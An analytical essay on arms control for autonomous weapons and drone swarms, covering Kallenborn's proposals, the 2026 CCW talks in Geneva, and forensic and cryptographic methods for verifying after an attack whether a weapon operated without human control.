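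To keep AFADS from terrorist groups, Kallenborn proposed extending UN Security Council Resolution 1540 to cover the swarms and their software. The resolution, adopted in 2004, requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors through criminal laws, physical security and export controls. It also covers unmanned systems specially designed to deliver those weapons, but not swarms carrying ordinary explosives.

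An extension would bind all states, including those outside the voluntary export-control groups. But any permanent member of the Security Council could veto it, and many governments might object to treating swarms like nuclear weapons. The extension would also do little about groups that build their own weapons. Kallenborn writes in the Brookings essay that autonomous weapons are simple enough for a classroom project. Large armed swarms are harder to build, so the extension makes more sense for AFADS than for autonomous weapons in general.

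Kallenborn also wants to reduce demand for swarms. Some states may decide against them because they are unreliable or legally doubtful, and others dislike all armed drones, as Germany did until April 2022. Better defences could also make swarms less attractive. High-powered microwaves can disable many drones at little cost per shot, although the Leonidas system costs about $16.5 million per platform, takes a few hours to set up and has a short range.

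### Showing other states what a weapon can do

States that won't accept limits may still want to convince others that their weapons are under control. Kallenborn's suggestions include operator authentication, which prevents a weapon from working until an authorised person proves their identity. This would give other states some assurance that a hacker or thief couldn't easily take over the weapon. It wouldn't show that the operator chose the target, because someone could log in once and let the software choose it.

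Air-gapped firing authorisation would keep the permission to fire on a system with no connection to other networks. This could give inspectors more evidence, because the separation is partly physical. If the trigger responded only to a separate device operated by a person, a foreign engineer could see that the targeting software had no way to fire the weapon. However, the owner would have to let that engineer look inside, and then convince other states that the rest of its weapons had the same design. It would also be easier to arrange on a fixed gun than on a drone in flight, which would need a radio link to the person giving permission. An enemy could jam that link, a weakness that autonomy was meant to remove.

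States could exchange safety methods without letting others inspect their weapons. They might explain, for instance, how they test target recognition in fog or how they stop one drone's error from spreading through a swarm. This would show how carefully a military tests, though not whether any particular weapon had passed. Even rivals have a reason to share, since neither side gains if the other's swarm strays over a border by accident. But the most useful information is also the most sensitive, because a state that describes its tests in detail may reveal when its weapons fail.

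Kallenborn also suggests adding a sub-category for swarms to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments voluntarily report their arms imports and exports each year. The Register already covers armed drones under combat aircraft, and states may also report their holdings and domestic purchases. A separate entry for swarms would show who was selling them to whom, and could give neighbours early warning of a build-up. It would not cover drones that became a swarm through a software update after the sale. It would also leave out home-built swarms unless states chose to report them, and Kallenborn expects states to build their own in the short term.

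In February 2023 the United States launched an initiative on the responsible military use of AI, which led to a political declaration that, unlike a treaty, is non-binding. In George Mason University's *US launches artificial intelligence military use initiative* (2023), Kallenborn said that taking the initiative to the international stage recognised concerns about autonomous weapons. Such a declaration can state a government's intentions, but it does not give other governments a way to check whether it acts on them.

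### The talks in Geneva

Efforts to agree on binding limits have centred on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision. In 2023 the parties asked an expert group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty. By September 2025, 42 countries had said the group's draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later, more than 70 had, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

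On September 5, 2026, the expert group agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as AFP reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes the expert group's report as heavily watered down and blames the Russian and US governments in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

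The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva that November to decide what to do next. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged it to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", Deen (2026) reported in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

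Løvold describes how the proposal was weakened over the final days. It began as a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and a sentence on the protocol's purpose said it would mainly clarify or codify existing law. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone seemed to understand, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At around two on Saturday morning, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed.

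The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" while conceding that people could see the glass as half empty. Support is broader outside the CCW. That autumn, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, but such resolutions aren't binding.

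The outcome casts some doubt on Kallenborn's idea that a narrower treaty would win over the military powers. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to any negotiations, so a shorter list of banned weapons would probably not have helped that week. A narrower treaty might still appeal to the United States, whose own directive is stricter about weapons that target people than about those that stop missiles. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, written before the conference, warned that a "ban or bust" view of the talks could hide points on which states already agree, but acknowledged that a closer look might reveal more disagreements.

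Campaigners want to go further than Kallenborn. Human Rights Watch (2020) argued that a new treaty could cover development and production as well as use, and could apply to the police as well as the military. It rejected political commitments and voluntary best practices as too weak. The argument for covering development is that governments find it easier to give up a weapon before they depend on it. A treaty that covered only use in war would let governments stockpile the weapons and would rely on every commander not to use them.

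Some doubt that anyone could enforce either kind of treaty. In Breaking Defense's *Should We Ban Killer Robots* (2019), the analyst Paul Scharre said that autonomous weapons "have all of the features that make arms control hard". A former defence official agreed that a treaty on lethal AI would be very difficult to monitor and enforce, but didn't rule one out.

Kallenborn's middle position, a partial ban, would give states less reason to cheat than a complete ban because they could keep their missile defences. But violations would be harder to establish, because investigators would have to find out what targets a weapon was choosing as well as whether it chose its own. In the Brookings essay, Kallenborn asks whether violators should face sanctions or even military action with the Security Council's approval, but does not answer the question.

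Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. The Ottawa Convention began that way. CCW members failed to agree on a full ban on anti-personnel mines in 1996, and Canada then invited willing states to write their own treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably start without Russia or the United States. By Kallenborn's reasoning in the 2024 brief, it could still slow the spread of swarms, because fewer states would be willing to supply the technology and know-how.

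## Verifying whether a weapon acted without human control

A treaty that banned autonomous weapons but allowed remotely operated ones would need a way to tell them apart. Arms inspectors usually work before anyone uses a weapon, by visiting factories, laboratories and bases. Kallenborn argues that for autonomous weapons, inspectors should focus on the attack and its aftermath.

### Why inspections come too early

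Nuclear inspectors can track material because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only specialised plants can make in quantity. They compare a plant's records with what they measure there. Similarly, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, which inspectors then visit. Any member can also request a short-notice inspection on another member's territory.

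The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its members spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. Kallenborn stresses that biological weapons require special materials and equipment, but this has not been enough to produce an inspection system. Autonomous weapons present a similar problem, because the permitted activity looks so much like the forbidden one. A vaccine plant uses fermenters that could also grow biological weapons, and a lawful drone may use the same kind of camera and image-recognition software as a prohibited one.

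Software is also hard to verify because even a complete inspection of a drone's code would show only what was installed that day. Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a state could update the code after the inspectors left, far more quickly than it could build another missile or enrichment plant. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), the physicist Jürgen Altmann calls it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone could not attack autonomously. He also expects armed forces to reject inspection of their code as too intrusive.

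Lamberth and Scharre describe two possible solutions. Devices on the weapon could alert inspectors whenever its software changed, or the maker could store the permitted code in hardware that nobody can rewrite. The alerts would need better technology than states have now, and a routine update just before a war might look like a violation. Unchangeable code would put an army at a serious disadvantage if its enemy could still improve its drones every week.

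### What investigators could look for

In his 2020 study, Kallenborn reasoned that if armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction and other swarms are not, states must be able to tell the difference. He proposed counting the armed drones in a swarm, because larger swarms need more autonomy, and asking researchers to find the number at which human control becomes virtually impossible. He also expected defenders to bring down some drones in any large attack, which would let states examine them. The 2025 article develops both ideas and calls for "post-hoc verification", or establishing after an attack whether someone used a restricted weapon.

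Watching the attack would provide some of the evidence. A drone that responds much faster than a person could may be making its own decisions, but observers can measure its response time only if they know when the target came into its view. A fast response also wouldn't prove that the drone acted without human control, because software can make last-second turns towards a target that a person chose a minute earlier, and a weapon with a human on the loop could react just as quickly. A state could program a short delay to hide a violation, but it would give up some of the speed that made autonomy attractive.

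The number of drones is another clue, since hundreds attacking together are unlikely to have a pilot each. They could still be following pre-programmed GPS routes, so Kallenborn would also look for adaptation, such as a group changing course after losing several drones. Adaptation would be evidence against a fixed route, but drones that can steer around a new air-defence battery may still need a person to approve their targets. Altmann suggests watching for a swarm that splits into many independent groups, because controlling them all would require an unrealistic number of operators.

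Recovered drones can provide more detail. Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones and lost a great many, so investigators have plenty of wreckage. Flight logs, images and video may show where a drone went and what its camera recorded. Organisations such as Conflict Armament Research trace the components, and reverse engineers work out what the hardware and software do together. Kallenborn doesn't expect this to work every time, because although investigators know the components and software of many commercial drones, military models are less familiar and may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

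If a drone seems unable to receive remote commands, Kallenborn regards this as strong evidence that it operated autonomously. The inference is weaker than he suggests. The lack of a receiver is strong evidence that nobody steered the drone in flight, but a drone flying to programmed coordinates doesn't need a receiver either.

He also treats a missing AI chip as strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. Yet he writes in the same article that a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills to build, and his own examples of autonomy include landmines. In the 1980s, Israel developed the Harpy, which circles for hours and dives at any radar it detects. His inference is more reasonable for a drone that has to pick people out of a camera image, though ordinary processors can run modest recognition software.

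Kallenborn is right that finding such a chip proves little. In June 2025 a Ukrainian specialist published photographs of a Shahed-136 with an Nvidia AI processor. But the same drone also carried a radio modem that let operators control it from up to 150 kilometres away, according to Litnarovych (2025) in *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone*.

Intercepted orders might show whether a commander told the crew to switch on the autonomous mode, which wreckage does not show. But a government that publishes an intercept also reveals how it intercepts communications. Kallenborn would also look at doctrine, training and public policy, since an army has to prepare its people to use a new kind of weapon. This evidence makes an allegation more or less plausible, but armies also train for things they never do, and governments can break their own policies.

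### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known allegation concerns an offensive near Tripoli in March 2020. A UN panel of experts reported a year later that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" (a Turkish quadcopter) and other loitering munitions had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity". Rešlová reproduces the passage in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

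Because the panel wrote "or", a reader can't tell which weapons attacked which people. A drone that doesn't require a data link may still have had one. The panel also never said outright that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone.

Kallenborn, who helped bring the passage to public attention, was careful about this at first. He wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case of its kind (quoted in WRVO, 2021). He thought the panel's wording "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical, noting that the fighting also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which made it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

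In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn said that the Kargu-2 was capable of attacking people autonomously, but that he didn't know whether anyone had used it that way. For him, the only real question was whether one operator had decided to use the autonomous mode against humans. In the 2025 article, he summarizes the UN report more loosely, writing that it alleges a Kargu-2 hunted down soldiers and leaving out the panel's "or". He also notes that Ismail Demir, Turkey's head of defence industries, denied the allegation but acknowledged that Turkish platforms can field the technology.

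Recovering a Kargu-2 might not have shown whether it had acted without human control. The UN's disarmament research institute warned in *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* that even a weapon's internal components won't always reveal what it can do. Finding working target-recognition software would only have confirmed a capability the manufacturer already advertised. Investigators would have needed a log from that flight showing which mode the operator had selected, and some reason to trust the log.

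### Two reports from Ukraine

Two reports from Ukraine revived the question in 2026, and they rest on very different evidence. On June 10, New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers in a Ukrainian test about two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), crews sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut to destroy whatever they found, and two Russian soldiers died. That article says a drone manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings. But Gerald Mako explains in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that the claim originated with that manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. The many later stories that repeat his account therefore add no independent support.

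Mako also notes that drones operating without a data link may leave no operator logs or video feeds. If the account is true, Ukraine's policies would have misled investigators. Officially, Ukraine doesn't field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* describes a ban on letting drones target people without human control in the final stage of an attack.

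The second report concerns a Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia that killed three civilians on July 6, 2026. This time investigators had wreckage. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, describes what Ukrainian officials and experts found. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that about six drones flew together without transmitting radio signals.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
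|---|---|---|
| No antenna and no radio signals | Nobody piloted the drones by radio | Control by fibre-optic cable, or a flight to programmed coordinates |
| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer | The drones could process images on board | Software that only navigates, or follows a target a person chose |
| Stored images of the terrain | The drones could find their way by landmarks | Who or what chose the target |
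| Code for recognising objects such as propane tanks | The drones could choose an object to hit | Whether that code guided the fatal flight |

The last item best distinguishes these drones from ordinary pre-programmed ones. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its product, but the public account of the code comes from officials and experts in Ukraine, which is a party to the war. The investigators were also lucky that the Russians had not encrypted the data and that some drones failed to explode. A state that expected such an examination could easily take more care.

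Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the computer data came from unexploded drones. The drone that killed the three civilians exploded, so the conclusion about its software seems to depend at least partly on similar drones, although Kramer writes that investigators also examined wreckage from that strike. The inference is reasonable for weapons of one type used in the same city, and it makes this case much stronger than the one in Libya.

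A treaty would still have to define what counts as choosing a target. According to Kramer's sources, a person programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and the software then chose what to hit there, most likely a propane tank. The software therefore chose the target only if the target was the tank rather than the station, which a person had chosen.

The use of a chemical weapon is easier to verify than autonomy, though Kallenborn doesn't make this comparison in the 2025 article. He noted in 2020 that chemical agents can persist for days or weeks. After the attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria in April 2017, laboratories found sarin or a similar substance in samples from victims and the site. A joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then traced the sarin's likely precursor to the Syrian government's stockpile. Sarin in a victim's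 blood is evidence that someone used a banned weapon, but a drone fragment is the same whether a person or a program chose the target. Most of the physical evidence of autonomy is therefore in the weapon, which the attack often destroys.

### Sealed records

Altmann and Mark Gubrud proposed a different approach in 2013. Under their scheme, states would have to keep evidence that people had controlled their attacks. It would work as follows:

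1. During each attack, a "black box" at the control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. Another on the weapon records when it fired.
2. Software runs each record through a cryptographic hash function, which turns it into a short code. Changing even one bit of the record would produce a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
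3. "Glass boxes" at the station and on the weapon store the codes and the times. The station sends its code to the weapon immediately after the attack, and the weapon's copy serves as proof that the two had a working link.
4. A treaty organisation collects the codes. Months later it selects some attacks, either at random or because they look suspicious, and asks for the original records. If the hash function produces the same codes again, nobody has altered the records since.

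The delay protects military secrets, since the organisation sees the records only once they can no longer affect the fighting. Altmann thinks the technical demands are modest because armed forces already record their remote attacks. Before any treaty exists, a trusted intermediary could hold the codes for states that volunteer to reassure others.

A matching code shows that a record is unchanged, but not that the human control was meaningful. An operator might have approved whatever the software suggested, although the video would show how long they took to decide. An army could also leave an attack out of the system. Forensics could help catch this, because a wreck with no corresponding code would need an explanation. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still have to study cheating systematically.

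The scheme is harder to apply to drones that destroy themselves when they hit. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station before the attack, but jamming could prevent that. Drones like those in Operation Spiderweb can finish a lawful strike without a link to the station, and might then leave an incomplete record.

Sealed records depend on the attacker's cooperation, because the state has to install the boxes, admit the inspectors and hand over the data. Forensic investigators need access to wreckage but not the attacker's permission, so they can examine the weapons of a state that has rejected every treaty. Altmann and Gubrud's scheme would be most useful to a state that is keeping the rules and wants to prove it.

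### Restricting what inspectors can see

Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states could avoid the software problem by limiting physical features such as size, weight, endurance or payload. If states feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, regardless of their software. Cold War treaties set a precedent by restricting whole classes of missiles, because inspectors would have struggled to tell which ones carried nuclear warheads.

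Such a rule would be easier to check, but armies would have to give up far more than under a ban on autonomy, including remotely piloted drones that they already use in enormous numbers. Altmann would prefer a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles because inspectors could look for bomb bays and weapon mounts, but he accepts that too many countries now own such vehicles. Small drones are also hard to classify by sight, since a soldier can strap a grenade to a hobby quadcopter minutes before using it. The approach looks more promising for larger weapons that few states have yet bought.

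### After a finding

Kallenborn hopes that proof of a violation would lead to economic or diplomatic sanctions, and that the threat of sanctions would discourage others. He doesn't expect this to prevent all use, but thinks it might deter the most egregious cases. A rule restricting such use would have to exist first. In Zaporizhzhia, the finding that the drones acted autonomously may make little legal difference. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming them at civilian objects such as petrol pumps, and deliberate attacks on civilian property are illegal however the attacker carries them out.

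Even a clear ban doesn't guarantee a response to violations. In autumn 2017 the joint UN and OPCW team blamed the Syrian government for the Khan Shaykhun attack, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. CWC members then acted under their own voting rules. In 2018 they gave the OPCW the power to identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also let its members act without the Security Council, but they couldn't suspend the voting rights of a state that had never joined.

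Military punishment also has a discouraging record. The United States struck Syria in April 2017 and, according to Kallenborn's study, again a year later after further use of chemical weapons. The first strike may have prevented some chemical attacks, but it didn't stop them all.

Lamberth and Scharre think states comply mainly because they fear an enemy will respond in kind. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. This kind of deterrence doesn't depend on a vote, but a mistake can make it fail. In August 1940 German bombers that had flown off course hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both sides soon abandoned the restraint they had shown in bombing cities.

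A similar mistake would be easy to make with drones, because a drone that loses contact with its operator and hits the wrong target may appear to have chosen that target itself. Ukraine's findings about the Zaporizhzhia strike became public seven weeks after the attack, and Altmann's checks could take months. An army that believed its enemy had broken the rules might switch its own drones to autonomous attack long before investigators finished.
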